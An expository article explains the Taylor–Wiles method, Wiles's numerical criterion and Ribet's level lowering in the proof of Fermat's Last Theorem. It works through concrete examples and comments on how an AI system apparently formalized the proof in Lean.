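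This parameter contributes 1 to the formula for the dimension of the Selmer group. Complex conjugation contributes −1, because the trace-zero matrices that commute with the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 form a one-dimensional space. The two cancel, which helps the Taylor–Wiles method use auxiliary primes to control the size of R.

If E has a node at p, its p-adic representation is ordinary rather than finite flat. Ordinary means that over the p-adic numbers its matrices are upper triangular in a suitable basis, with an unramified character in the lower right corner. Wiles's theorem covers both flat and ordinary lifts. Buzzard notes in his Xena post that Anthropic's repository develops Fontaine theory to study the flat ones.

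### Minimal and non-minimal lifts

At primes other than p, the strictest reasonable condition is that a lift should ramify no more than ρ̄ does. DDT express the conditions with a finite set Σ of primes at which they relax the rules. At a prime q outside Σ and different from p:

- if ρ̄ is unramified at q, the lift must also be unramified there;
- if ρ̄ ramifies at q, ramification must act on the lift through matrices with rows (1, ∗) and (0, 1) in a suitable basis.

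If p is outside Σ and ρ̄ is finite flat at p, the lift must also be finite flat at p. A lift is called minimal if it satisfies these rules with Σ empty.

The curve of conductor 78 has minimal discriminant −2¹⁶ · 3⁵ · 13. Since 5 divides the exponent of 3, the curve's mod 5 representation is unramified at 3. But the curve has a node at 3, so its 5-adic representation ramifies there and is not a minimal lift. The curve of conductor 26 has minimal discriminant −2 · 13, and its 5-adic representation is minimal. The minimal R = T theorem gives R = Z₅ in this example, so the curve of conductor 26 provides the only minimal lift. Proving that the curve of conductor 78 is modular requires the larger rings that allow ramification at 3.

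The Frey curve can present the same difficulty. If the exponent of an odd prime q ≠ 3 in abc is a positive multiple of 3, so is its exponent in the minimal discriminant, and the 3-adic representation is not minimal at q. If n = 19 and b is twice an odd number, the exponent of 2 in the minimal discriminant is 38 − 8 = 30. Since 30 is divisible by both 3 and 5, neither the 3-adic nor the 5-adic representation would be minimal at 2, so switching between 3 and 5 doesn't avoid the difficulty. The definition of a Frey package doesn't exclude this case.

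Even the minimal theorem must start from an eigenform of the smallest possible level, which the Langlands–Tunnell theorem does not usually provide. For the curves of conductor 11, it gave a weight-1 form whose level is divisible by 11². Wiles's argument therefore uses level lowering at p = 3 or 5 before the Frey curve is known to be modular.

### Wiles's numerical criterion

DDT go from the minimal case to larger sets Σ by comparing two numbers. Fix an eigenform f that corresponds to a minimal lift, and suppose for simplicity that f has coefficients in Z_p. Then f gives maps from both R and T to Z_p.

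The first number is the size of ℘/℘², where ℘ is the kernel of R → Z_p. It measures how many lifts lie close to the representation of f, and one can compute it from a Selmer group. If R = Z_p[X]/(g(X)) and f corresponds to X = 0, the number is the largest power of p dividing g′(0).

The second number measures congruences between f and the other eigenforms in T. Take the elements of T whose entries are zero at every eigenform except f. Their entries at f are the multiples of some power of p, and this power is the second number.

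For the form of level 26, with ramification allowed at 3, the ring is Z₅[X]/(X² − 5X). The derivative of X² − 5X at 0 is −5, so the first number is 5. The element 5 − X of T is the pair (5, 0), so the second number is also 5.

The first number is always at least as large as the second. By Wiles's criterion, they are equal and finite exactly when R → T is an isomorphism and both rings are complete intersections, meaning that each is the quotient of a power series ring in s variables by s equations. The hypothetical larger ring with a third lift at X = 10 would fail this test because the derivative of its defining equation at 0 is 50, so the first number would be 25, while the second would still be 5.

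The two numbers can also differ when R = T. Suppose R and T were both the ring of all triples of 5-adic integers congruent to one another modulo 5. The first number would be 25 and the second 5. Describing this ring takes two variables and three equations, so it isn't a complete intersection.

Now add a prime q ≠ p to Σ, and suppose that ρ̄ is unramified at q. Let α and β be the eigenvalues of Frob_q on the p-adic representation of f, so that α + β = a_q and αβ = q. A calculation with Selmer groups shows that the first number grows at most by the power of p that divides

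(q − 1)(α² − 1)(β² − 1) = (q − 1)((q + 1)² − a_q²).

The second number grows by at least the same factor. Most of this growth comes from comparing J₀(N) with J₀(Nq), where N is the level of f. Two natural maps from X₀(Nq) to X₀(N) give a map from two copies of J₀(N) to J₀(Nq) and another map back. Their composite is the matrix with rows (q + 1, T_q) and (T_q, q + 1), whose determinant is (q + 1)² − T_q². Wiles generalized a result of Ribet to show that this determinant accounts for new congruences. The factor q − 1 comes from forms whose level is divisible by q².

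In the example, q = 3 and a₃ = 1, so the expression is 2 · (16 − 1) = 30, and the largest power of 5 dividing it is 5. Both numbers are 1 in the minimal case, where R = T = Z₅, and both become 5 after the prime 3 is added.

The general argument works in the same way. The Taylor–Wiles method shows that the minimal ring T is a complete intersection, and in the minimal case the two numbers are equal. Adding a prime q to Σ multiplies the first number by at most a certain factor and the second by at least that factor. The first is never smaller than the second, so they remain equal, and R = T holds for the larger set. Similar calculations cover the cases where ρ̄ ramifies at q or q = p.

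### Which R = T did Claude prove?

Twenty-five minutes after the proof was completed, Claude posted a status note that listed "the minimal R = T theorem" among the results in the tree. Anthropic describes this part only as the modularity lifting step the proof needs. In DDT's approach, minimal R = T is not enough for a Frey curve with n = 19 and b twice an odd number. Since the Lean proof is complete and covers n = 19, it must also contain an argument that handles non-minimal lifts or avoids them.

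Anthropic does not say in its timeline which argument Claude used. The numerical criterion is most likely, because Anthropic states that the proof follows DDT, and the status note may cover only the hardest part of the lifting argument. But a later method by Christopher Skinner and Wiles would also fit. It passes to a larger number field, over which one can find a modular lift that ramifies in the same way as the lift in question. This requires modular forms over other fields and base change, so it would depart considerably from DDT.

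In a later assessment that Anthropic quotes, Claude describes its version of Wiles's theorem as restricted and notes that the Lean code treats modularity and semistability as properties of a chosen equation. The Frey curve is semistable, but its equation y² = x(x − a^n)(x + b^n) has a cusp modulo 2, so a theorem that assumes a semistable equation does not apply to that equation directly.

At 10:02 pm on Day 11, one agent recorded that "R = T closed and cascaded to the root", where the root is Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles's lifting argument depends on level lowering at 3 and 5, which may be why the agents finished lifting and Ribet's theorem together. Anthropic does not say which statement was proved last.

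## The Taylor–Wiles method: auxiliary primes and patching

Wiles's first proof failed at R = T in the minimal case. He announced the proof in June 1993, and according to Anthropic, a reviewer's question exposed the gap about two months into the checking. To prove the inequality in his numerical criterion, which the course notes *Math 252* compare with the analytic class number formula, Wiles needed an upper bound for the size of a Selmer group, and his calculation of that bound was incomplete. He worked on the gap for a year, first alone and then with Taylor, before returning to an approach he had discarded. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, dates the completed proof to September 1994 and notes that their joint paper avoids the gap instead of closing it. Taylor and Wiles prove that T is a complete intersection, and the bound follows without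 a direct calculation.

The Taylor–Wiles method allows ramification at r well-chosen extra primes. This enlarges both R and T, but r generators are still enough for R. As the primes vary, the enlarged rings approach a power series ring, where a dimension count shows that R and T are equal.

### Taylor–Wiles primes

For a whole number k, a Taylor–Wiles prime for ρ̄ is a prime q ≡ 1 (mod p^k) at which ρ̄ is unramified and for which the matrix ρ̄(Frob_q) has two distinct eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues lie in a larger finite field, we enlarge the coefficients to include them.

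An example is p = 3 and the curve y² + y = x³ − x² of conductor 11. The trace of Frob₇ is −2, so its characteristic polynomial modulo 3 is X² + 2X + 1 = (X + 1)². The eigenvalue −1 is repeated, so 7 is not a Taylor–Wiles prime. The trace of Frob₁₉ is 0, so its characteristic polynomial modulo 3 is X² + 1, with roots i and −i in the field with 9 elements. Since these roots are distinct and 19 = 1 + 2 · 9, 19 is a Taylor–Wiles prime with k = 2.

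The distinct eigenvalues force every lift to be diagonal at q. In a lift, ramification at q acts through the powers of a single matrix τ, which reduces to the identity. Let σ be the matrix of a Frobenius element. The two satisfy

στσ⁻¹ = τ^q.

Because the eigenvalues of σ stay distinct after reduction, we can choose a basis in which σ is diagonal, with entries u and v. Let b and c be the off-diagonal entries of τ. The upper-right entry of στσ⁻¹ is (u/v)b, and that of τ^q is qb plus terms in which b or c is multiplied by an element of the maximal ideal. Equating these entries shows that (u/v − q)b is a sum of such terms. Since q ≡ 1 and u/v is not congruent to 1, u/v − q is invertible, so b is also a sum of such terms. The same holds for c. Repeatedly substituting these expressions into each other shows that b and c lie in every power of the maximal ideal, so both are zero.

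The determinant of a lift is unramified at q, so τ has diagonal entries t and t⁻¹. Since σ and τ commute, the relation becomes τ^(q−1) = I. Since t reduces to 1, its order is a power of p dividing q − 1. Let Δ_q be the largest quotient of p-power order of the multiplicative group of nonzero remainders modulo q. Then a lift determines a character of Δ_q, and setting t = 1 removes the ramification at q.

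For a set Q of Taylor–Wiles primes, let R_Q be the ring of lifts that may also ramify at the primes in Q, and let Δ_Q be the product of the groups Δ_q. The values t make R_Q an algebra over the group ring Z_p[Δ_Q]. Setting every t equal to 1 gives back R.

### The Hecke algebra grows by the same group

T_Q comes from eigenforms that may ramify at the primes in Q. To study them, one uses a curve X_Q that covers X₀(Nq₁…q_r) with covering group Δ_Q. For p = 3, the level sometimes needs an extra prime to ensure that no point of X_Q has a nontrivial stabilizer. Each triangle in a sufficiently fine triangulation of X₀(Nq₁…q_r) lifts to |Δ_Q| triangles on X_Q, which Δ_Q permutes freely. The lifted triangulation therefore gives free modules over Z_p[Δ_Q].

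Localizing at ρ̄ removes the homology in degrees 0 and 2, because its Hecke eigenvalues are ℓ + 1, which belong to reducible representations. Only the homology in degree 1 remains, and it is free over Z_p[Δ_Q]. Choosing one of the two Frobenius eigenvalues at each q gives a free module M_Q. Dividing out the action of Δ_Q then gives the corresponding module M at the original level.

This last step would fail if an eigenform with q exactly once in its level were congruent to one of the original forms. Such a congruence requires p to divide (q + 1)² − a_q², the determinant from Wiles's level-raising calculation. If α and β are the eigenvalues of Frob_q, then αβ = q ≡ 1 and

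(q + 1)² − a_q² ≡ 4αβ − (α + β)² = −(α − β)² (mod p),

which is not zero at a Taylor–Wiles prime.

For the curve of conductor 11, R = T = Z₃ in the minimal case. Allowing ramification at 19, and adjoining i to the coefficients, turns both rings into

Z₃[i][X]/((1 + X)⁹ − 1).

The nine solutions for 1 + X are the ninth roots of 1. The root 1 gives the original form, and the other eight give eigenforms of level 11 · 19². Wiles's first number for this ring is the derivative of (1 + X)⁹ − 1 at 0, which is 9. The growth formula gives the same factor, the largest power of 3 dividing (19 − 1)(20² − 0²) = 7200.

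### Counting generators with Selmer groups

Let V be the space of 2×2 matrices of trace zero over the finite field. A Galois symmetry g sends a matrix M in V to ρ̄(g)Mρ̄(g)⁻¹. The functions c in the Selmer group of R take values in V and satisfy

c(gh) = c(g) + g·c(h)

and certain local conditions. Functions of the form c(g) = g·v − v count as zero. Without the local conditions, the same definition gives the first cohomology group of V.

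A dual Selmer group uses the space V(1), where g acts as on V but with an extra factor χ(g), the determinant of ρ̄(g). Its local conditions are complementary, so relaxing the conditions on one group tightens them on the other. Duality theorems of Georges Poitou and John Tate lead to a formula of Wiles for the dimension of the Selmer group minus the dimension of its dual. Under the hypotheses of the lifting theorem, the difference is a sum of local terms:

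| Place | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The real numbers | −1 |
| The prime p | At most 1 |
| Any other prime, with minimal conditions | 0 |
| A Taylor–Wiles prime, with ramification allowed | 1 |

Each local term is the dimension of the space of permitted local classes minus the dimension of the space of matrices in V fixed by the local symmetries. At a Taylor–Wiles prime, one parameter changes the eigenvalues of Frobenius and another changes t, so the space of permitted classes has dimension 2. The fixed matrices are the diagonal ones of trace zero, which form a space of dimension 1, so the local term is 2 − 1 = 1.

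In the minimal case the Selmer group therefore has dimension at most r, where r is the dimension of the dual Selmer group. If r = 0, R needs no generators over Z_p, so it is a quotient of Z_p. Since R maps onto T, which contains Z_p, both rings equal Z_p.

If the dual Selmer group has dimension r > 0, we add a set Q of r Taylor–Wiles primes. Allowing ramification at a prime q requires classes in the dual Selmer group to vanish at q. This is a single linear condition, so it lowers the dimension by exactly one if some class does not already vanish there. After r such primes, the dual Selmer group is zero, and the formula gives a Selmer group of dimension at most r. So r elements generate R_Q, but R_Q now describes lifts that may also ramify at the primes in Q.

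### Finding enough primes

We need a Taylor–Wiles prime at which a given nonzero dual class c does not vanish. Let F_k be the field generated by the p^k-th roots of unity and the coordinates of the curve's p-torsion points.

1. Show that c remains nonzero on the symmetries that fix F_k. A class that became zero there would come from the first cohomology of the finite group Gal(F_k/Q) with coefficients in V(1), so it is enough to prove that this cohomology is zero. On the symmetries that fix F_k, c is an ordinary homomorphism, and its values span a nonzero subspace of V(1) that the Galois group preserves.

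2. Choose a symmetry g that fixes the p^k-th roots of 1 and whose matrix has distinct eigenvalues, so that some of these values are not of the form g·v − v. If p = 5 and the image of ρ̄ is the whole group of invertible matrices, g can act as the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 3, whose determinant is 1. The matrices g·v − v are then those with zeros on the diagonal. The values of c span all of V(1), because it has no smaller nonzero invariant subspace, so one of them has a nonzero diagonal.

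3. If c(g) is not of the form g·v − v, keep g. Otherwise, choose a symmetry h that fixes F_k and for which c(h) is not of that form. Then c(hg) = c(h) + c(g), so hg has the required property. A density theorem provides infinitely many primes q whose Frobenius elements act in the required way.

The second step uses the condition that ρ̄ stays irreducible over Q(√5), or over Q(√−3) when p = 3. If ρ̄ became diagonal over that field, every available g would be diagonal in the same basis. A class whose values over that field had zeros on the diagonal would then vanish at every Taylor–Wiles prime.

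According to Anthropic, Claude's lemma about a ramified prime, from Day 4, was also meant for this step. The ramification matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) would show that the image of ρ̄ contains SL₂, the group of matrices of determinant 1, because every irreducible image over the field with p elements that contains this matrix does. The published lifting theorem does not require an image this large, since it also covers images whose order is not divisible by p.

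### Frobenius's density theorem and Chebotarev's

On Day 1, Claude proved the existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes and what Anthropic calls "the Frobenius density theorem behind it". Georg Frobenius published this theorem in 1896, and Nikolai Chebotarev proved a stronger one in 1922.

Let G be the Galois group of a finite extension of the rationals. Chebotarev's theorem says that the Frobenius elements fall into each conjugacy class of G with a frequency proportional to its size. Frobenius's theorem uses larger classes. The class of an element σ of G consists of all conjugates of the powers σ^j with j coprime to the order of σ.

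The field of fifth roots of 1 shows the difference between Frobenius's theorem and Chebotarev's. Its symmetries correspond to the remainders 1, 2, 3 and 4 modulo 5. In Frobenius's theorem, 2 and 3 belong to one class because 2³ leaves remainder 3. The theorem therefore gives only their combined share, which is half of all primes, whereas Chebotarev's theorem gives a quarter for each.

Frobenius's theorem is easier because one can prove it by counting roots of polynomials. The zeta function of a number field has a simple pole at 1, so an irreducible polynomial has one root modulo q on average over primes q. The polynomial x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1 has four roots when q ≡ 1 (mod 5) and none for the other remainders, so a quarter of all primes leave remainder 1. The polynomial x² + x − 1 has two roots when q leaves remainder 1 or 4, so half of all primes leave one of those remainders. Counting roots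 can't distinguish remainder 2 from remainder 3, because the field of fifth roots of 1 has no other subfields except the rationals.

The weaker theorem is enough for Taylor–Wiles primes, because the conditions on σ depend only on the subgroup it generates. If j is coprime to the order of σ, then σ and σ^j are powers of each other and generate the same subgroup. They therefore fix the same roots of 1, and if one has distinct eigenvalues, so does the other. Whether a cohomology class vanishes on this subgroup does not depend on which of the two generates it. However, σ and σ^j can have different traces, which is why the earlier argument that matching traces determine a representation used Chebotarev's theorem.

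### The exceptional cohomology at 5

The first step above requires a cohomology group to be zero. At 6:09 pm on Day 5, while checking the Taylor–Wiles argument, Claude tried to remember why p = 5 needs special care. This case matters because the proof lifts at 5 whenever it uses the 3–5 switch. Claude recalled that the first cohomology of SL₂ over the field with p elements is nonzero for one space of polynomials, those of degree p − 3 in two variables. For p = 5 these are the quadratic polynomials, which form a representation of SL₂ isomorphic to V.

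One can write down a nonzero class. Matrices of determinant 1 over the field with 5 elements act on V through A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects. The vectors of length 5 with entries modulo 5 that add up to zero form a space containing (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), because 5 = 0 modulo 5. The quotient of this space by the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is three-dimensional and isomorphic to V.

Let e = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and define c(g) = g·e − e. The entries of c(g) add up to zero, so c takes values in V. Suppose c(g) = g·v − v for some v in V and all g in A₅. Then each g fixes e − v up to adding a constant vector. These constants give a homomorphism from A₅ to a group of order 5, which is trivial because A₅ is simple, so A₅ fixes e − v exactly. The five entries of e − v are then equal, so they add up to zero. But they must add up to 1, because the entries of e add up to 1 and those of v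 add up to 0. This contradiction shows that c is not zero in cohomology.

Assuming that the representation is irreducible over Q(√5) does not exclude this case. If the projective image (the image modulo scalar matrices) is S₅, it becomes A₅ over Q(√5), and the representation is still irreducible.

The argument works because its coefficients are V(1) rather than V. In the Galois group of the field cut out by V and the fifth roots of 1, Claude considered the subgroup that acts trivially on V. This subgroup acts on V(1) through χ, and its order is not divisible by 5. If χ is nontrivial on the subgroup, then the subgroup fixes no nonzero vector of V(1) and its first cohomology with coefficients in V(1) is zero. By the inflation–restriction sequence, the first cohomology of the whole group is then also zero.

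If χ were trivial on them, the fifth roots of 1 would lie in the field cut out by V, whose Galois group is S₅. The field generated by these roots has a cyclic Galois group of order 4, so S₅ would have a cyclic quotient of order 4. This is impossible because the largest commutative quotient of S₅ has order 2.

Claude was reconstructing the argument from memory of DDT and of Wiles's Proposition 1.11, and the quoted passage contains several false starts. The conclusion is correct, though, and a short calculation confirms it when the image of ρ̄ consists of all invertible matrices. Choose a symmetry z that acts as 2I on the 5-torsion. It acts trivially on V, but its determinant is 4 = −1, so it multiplies V(1) by −1. It also commutes with every symmetry of F_k, because scalar matrices commute with all matrices and the symmetries of roots of 1 commute with one another. Expanding c(zg) = c(gz)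 gives

c(z) − c(g) = c(g) + g·c(z).

Modulo 5, this means c(g) = g·v − v with v = 2c(z), so every class is zero. This calculation works for all k at once, while the cohomology computation in Claude's passage covers only the field with the fifth roots of 1. The calculation also agrees with the published lifting theorem, which has no exception for mod 5 representations with this image.

This argument depends on working over the rationals. It can fail over a number field that contains √5, because the fifth roots of 1 then generate an extension of degree at most 2, and S₅ has a quotient of order 2.

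For lifting at 3, the inflation–restriction argument uses a normal subgroup of order 8 in SL₂ over the field with 3 elements. The argument works because 3 does not divide 8 and the subgroup fixes no nonzero matrix in V. Scalar matrices do not help here, since I and −I both have determinant 1.

The existence theorem for Taylor–Wiles primes was finished four days before Claude checked the case p = 5. Anthropic does not say whether the theorem took the vanishing of cohomology as a hypothesis or its proof already covered p = 5.

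### Patching

For each k, the method uses a set Q_k of r Taylor–Wiles primes, each congruent to 1 modulo p^k, that together reduce the dual Selmer group to zero. The sets for different k need not share any primes, so there are no natural maps between their deformation rings. Patching still constructs a limit by comparing the rings as abstract algebraic objects.

Deformations of a character modulo 3 give a simple example. If ramification is allowed at a prime q, the deformation ring is Z₃[X]/((1 + X)^N − 1), where N is the largest power of 3 dividing q − 1. For q = 7, 19, 109 and 163, N is 3, 9, 27 and 81. Characters ramified at 19 are unrelated to those ramified at 7, but the rings approach the power series ring Z₃X as N grows.

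In general, let P = Z_pX₁, …, X_r and S = Z_pY₁, …, Y_r. Each enlarged deformation ring is a quotient of P because r elements generate it. S acts on the module M_k for Q_k, with each 1 + Y_i acting as a generator of the corresponding group Δ_q.

1. For m ≤ k, divide M_k by p^m and by the elements (1 + Y_i)^(p^m) − 1. The result is a finite module, free over a finite quotient of S. Its rank d does not depend on k, because setting every Y_i to zero in M_k always gives M. Record the action of each X_i on it, the elements of P through which the Y_i act, and the map from P to a finite quotient of R, all to the precision that m allows.

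2. For each m there are only finitely many possibilities for these data, so one of them occurs for infinitely many k. Choose one for m = 1. Among the values of k that produce it, choose data for m = 2 that also occur infinitely often, and continue in this way. This is a compactness argument, and each choice reduces to the one before it.

3. Combine the chosen modules into a limit M_∞. It is free of rank d over S, and P also acts on it. Each Y_i acts as some element y_i of P. Setting the Y_i to zero turns M_∞ into M, and the map from P to R sends every y_i to zero.

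P and S both have dimension r + 1, one for p and one for each variable. Because M_∞ is free over S, the elements p, y₁, …, y_r form a regular sequence on it, meaning that each acts injectively on the quotient of M_∞ by the earlier ones. No regular sequence on a nonzero P-module can be longer than r + 1, so this one has the maximal length. By a theorem of Maurice Auslander and David Buchsbaum, a finitely generated module over a power series ring like P is free if it has a regular sequence of this length. So M_∞ is free over P.

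Dividing by the y_i shows that M is free over P/(y₁, …, y_r). The action of this ring on M passes through the surjections

P/(y₁, …, y_r) → R → T.

A nonzero element of the first ring acts on M as a nonzero map, so neither map sends it to zero. Both maps are therefore isomorphisms, and R = T. The ring also has r generators and r relations, so it is a complete intersection, as Wiles's numerical criterion requires.

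For example, suppose r = 1, p = 5 and Y acts as X² − 5X. Then P is free of rank 2 over S, with basis 1 and X. Setting Y to zero gives Z₅[X]/(X² − 5X), the ring that described the curves of conductor 26 and 78. The ring of triples of 5-adic integers congruent to one another is not a complete intersection, so it cannot arise this way.

### The 1995 version and the later form

Taylor and Wiles patched Hecke rings instead of modules, so they needed the rings T_Q to be free over Z_p[Δ_Q]. The triangulation argument proves only that the homology is free. To deduce that T_Q is free, one also needs a multiplicity-one theorem, namely that the localized homology is free of rank 2 over the Hecke algebra. Fujiwara (1995) points out in *Complete intersection property of Hecke algebras* that Taylor and Wiles implicitly used such a theorem, which rests on the q-expansion principle for modular forms. Roughly,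 the principle is that a form's q-series determines it, even modulo p.

Fred Diamond and Kazuhiro Fujiwara later removed this requirement by patching the modules themselves, as in the argument above. The argument then proves that M is free over T, and multiplicity one follows. This form is easier to extend to settings where q-expansions are less helpful. Fujiwara's *Deformation Rings and Hecke Algebras in the Totally Real Case* (2006) identifies deformation rings with Hecke algebras over totally real fields, using a criterion that establishes freeness and the complete intersection property together.

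It is unclear from Anthropic's account which version Claude formalized. Claude followed DDT's exposition of the 1995 argument, but partly adapted its deformation rings and patching from Imperial's files. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* bases Imperial's strategy on refinements that include Diamond and Fujiwara's, so the patching code may well use modules. But module patching would also be compatible with the 1995 proof, because that proof's Hecke rings are modules over themselves. One could tell the versions apart by checking whether the Lean proof establishes multiplicity one before patching or obtains it afterwards.

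## Ribet's level lowering and the contradiction at level 2

Modularity lifting gives the Frey curve an eigenform with the right coefficients. Every elliptic curve over the rationals has such an eigenform, so the contradiction comes instead from the curve's mod p representation, where p is the exponent in Fermat's equation. This representation ramifies at so few primes that an eigenform of level 2 should produce it, but there are no eigenforms of level 2.

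Frey suggested in 1984 that his curve could not be modular. According to MIT's notes, Serre then reduced this suggestion to the epsilon conjecture, a precise statement about modular forms and Galois representations. *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* dates Serre's work to 1985. Ribet proved the conjecture in 1986 and published the proof in 1990.

### From the conductor down to level 2

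Let p be an odd prime, and let ρ̄ be an irreducible mod p representation that comes from an eigenform of level N. Let ℓ be a prime that divides N exactly once, and suppose that ρ̄ is unramified at ℓ, or finite flat if ℓ = p. By Ribet's theorem, ρ̄ also comes from an eigenform of level N/ℓ if either ℓ ≢ 1 (mod p) or p does not divide N.

For the Frey curve, N is the conductor, the product of the primes dividing abc. If p is one of these primes, we remove it first, which the theorem allows because p ≢ 1 (mod p). After that p no longer divides the level, and we can remove the other odd primes in any order. Only 2 remains, because the representation ramifies there. If abc were 210 and the exponent 17, the levels could be 210, 70, 14 and 2. The eigenform changes at each step, but its coefficients stay the same modulo a prime above 17. Stopping at level 14 would not give a contradiction, because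 there is an eigenform of that level.

The Lean definition of a modular elliptic curve allows the eigenform to have any level, so a proof that starts from this definition must first show that the level can be taken to be the curve's conductor. In the literature, this follows from a theorem of Henri Carayol. Anthropic's timeline does not cover how Claude handled this step.

At level 2, the surface X₀(2) covers the sphere X₀(1) with three sheets. All three meet above one point, two of them meet above another, and two meet above the cusp. The Riemann–Hurwitz formula gives

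2g − 2 = 3 · (−2) + 2 + 1 + 1 = −2,

so the genus is 0 and there are no nonzero cusp forms of weight 2.

Counting zeros also shows that there is no nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2. A nonzero modular form of weight 2 on a group whose surface covers X₀(1) with d sheets has a total of 2d/12 zeros, if zeros at certain symmetric points count as fractions. For level 2 the total is 1/2. A nonzero cusp form would vanish at both cusps of X₀(2) and so have at least two zeros. The Eisenstein series of level 2 vanishes at neither cusp, and its zero at z = (1 + i)/2 counts as 1/2.

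In Lean, the contradiction needs only part of the definition `ModularRepOfLevel`. At level 2 the definition requires an eigenform whose coefficient of q is 1, so it can't be zero. Asher describes the end of the formal proof as a nonzero cusp form in a space that contains only zero. The proof uses the congruences with the Frey curve's traces only to get down to level 2.

### Supersingular points and the toric part

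To remove ℓ, we write N = ℓM and reduce X₀(N) modulo ℓ. A point of X₀(ℓM) is an elliptic curve with a cyclic subgroup of order M and a subgroup of order ℓ. Modulo ℓ, the second subgroup must be the kernel of either the Frobenius map F or the dual map V. Each choice gives a copy of X₀(M). On a supersingular curve the two kernels coincide, so the two copies cross at the supersingular points.

Deligne and Michael Rapoport constructed this model of the curve. Helm (2018), in *Mazur's principle for U(2,1) Shimura varieties*, names the model and the theory of how Jacobians reduce as the two key tools behind the easier half of Ribet's theorem.

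As in the proof of Mazur's theorem, gluing line bundles on the two copies takes a nonzero number λ_s at each supersingular point s, and a common factor in the λ_s makes no difference. The identity component of the reduced Jacobian therefore has two parts:

- a torus T, which is a product of multiplicative groups and contains the choices of λ_s;
- a quotient J₀(M) × J₀(M), which comes from eigenforms of level M.

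If ρ̄ appears in the quotient, it comes from level M, so ℓ has been removed from the level. The difficult case is when ρ̄ appears only in T.

We can describe T by its character group X, the group of algebraic maps from T to the nonzero numbers that respect multiplication. Such a map is a product of powers λ_s^(n_s), and multiplying every λ_s by the same number leaves this product unchanged exactly when the exponents n_s add up to zero. So X consists of the integer combinations of supersingular points whose coefficients add up to zero, and we can calculate with X by hand.

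When ℓ divides the level, the Hecke operator at ℓ is written U_ℓ. Ribet showed that it acts on X as Frobenius, which replaces each supersingular point by the one with coordinates raised to the ℓ-th power. Frobenius also acts on the points of T, where it permutes the λ_s and raises them to the ℓ-th power. On the torsion points of T it follows that

U_ℓ ∘ Frob_ℓ = ℓ.

According to Anthropic, Claude derived this identity from Ribet's result on Day 7, while checking another agent's statement. Supersingular points have coordinates in the field with ℓ² elements, so applying Frobenius twice leaves them unchanged, and therefore U_ℓ² = 1. On any part of T where U_ℓ acts as multiplication by a number, that number is 1 or −1, and Frob_ℓ acts as multiplication by ℓ or −ℓ.

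### Claude's test case in characteristic 11

For ℓ = 11 and M = 1, the two copies of X₀(1) are projective lines, and there are two supersingular curves. One is y² = x³ + 1, with j-invariant 0. Every number has exactly one cube root modulo 11, so x³ + 1 takes each value once, and the curve has 12 points. The other is y² = x³ + x, with j-invariant 1728. Replacing x with −x negates x³ + x, and −1 is not a square modulo 11, so for each nonzero x, exactly one of x and −x gives two points. This curve also has 12 points, so both curves have trace 0 and are supersingular.

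The endomorphisms of a supersingular curve form a ring inside a quaternion algebra, a four-dimensional number system with noncommutative multiplication. Over the real numbers, or over the ℓ-adic numbers for a prime ℓ, a quaternion algebra becomes either the ring of 2×2 matrices or a system in which every nonzero element has an inverse. In the second case, the algebra ramifies over the reals or at ℓ, respectively. The algebra for supersingular curves in characteristic 11 ramifies at 11 and over the reals, and its class number is the number of these curves up to isomorphism.

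On Day 8 another agent proposed a test case for the hard half of Ribet's argument, with class number 2. Claude at first remembered the class number as 1. It then tried Eichler's mass formula, which says that the reciprocals of the orders of the automorphism groups add up to (ℓ − 1)/24. For ℓ = 11 this is 10/24 = 5/12. With only one curve, the sum would be 1 divided by a whole number, and 5/12 doesn't have that form. Claude then recalled the two j-invariants and concluded that the class number is 2. The curves have 6 and 4 automorphisms, and

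1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12,

as the formula requires.

The same two points also give the eigenform of level 11. T₂ sends each curve to its quotients by the three subgroups of order 2. The automorphisms of the first curve permute its three subgroups, so the quotients are all isomorphic, and they have j-invariant 1728. For the second curve, one quotient has j-invariant 1728 and two have j-invariant 0. Therefore

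T₂([0] − [1728]) = 3[1728] − (2[0] + [1728]) = −2([0] − [1728]),

and −2 is the coefficient of q² in the form. Both j-invariants lie in the field with 11 elements, so Frobenius fixes the two points and U₁₁ = 1, which is the coefficient of q¹¹.

The automorphisms also explain the component group. Near a crossing whose elliptic curve has 2e automorphisms, X₀(11) looks like xy = 11^e, and separating the two lines there requires e − 1 extra lines. The crossings have e = 3 and e = 2, so the two original lines and the 2 + 1 extra lines form a ring of five components, as expected from the exponent in the discriminant −11⁵.

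In characteristic 11, however, one cannot see how Frobenius permutes the points, and this caused Claude trouble about forty minutes later. The Atkin–Lehner involution w takes the quotient of an elliptic curve by its subgroup of order ℓ. Claude first calculated that w fixes every supersingular point, which contradicted Ribet's paper. But on a supersingular curve the subgroup is the kernel of Frobenius, so the quotient is the Frobenius image of the curve. According to Anthropic, Claude found this missing Frobenius twist when it recomputed. Since w also swaps the two copies of X₀(M), it acts on X as −Frobenius, and U_ℓ = −w.

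The twist first matters at the prime 37, where Frobenius fixes one supersingular point s₀ and swaps the other two, s₁ and s₂. It multiplies s₁ − s₂ by −1 and fixes s₁ + s₂ − 2s₀. These combinations correspond to the two elliptic curves that make up J₀(37), whose eigenforms have q³⁷ coefficients −1 and 1 respectively.

### Mazur's principle

The easier half of the theorem, known as Mazur's principle, covers primes ℓ ≢ 1 (mod p). For ℓ ≠ p, it works as follows.

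1. Find a copy V of ρ̄ among the p-torsion points of J₀(ℓM). Since V is unramified at ℓ, its points reduce modulo ℓ without any of them coinciding.

2. Show that V reduces into the identity component. *A geometric Jacquet-Langlands correspondence for paramodular Siegel threefolds* (2019) names the essential ingredient, which is that the component group is Eisenstein. This means that each T_r acts on it as r + 1, as it would on a reducible representation, so the irreducible V has no image there. At level 11, for example, T₂ acts on the group of five components as −2, which equals 2 + 1 modulo 5.

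3. If V has a nonzero image in J₀(M) × J₀(M), then ρ̄ comes from an eigenform of level M, as desired.

4. Otherwise V lies in the torus T. Then Frob_ℓ acts on V as ℓ or −ℓ times the identity, so its determinant is ℓ². But its determinant must be ℓ. So ℓ² ≡ ℓ, which means that ℓ ≡ 1 (mod p), contrary to assumption.

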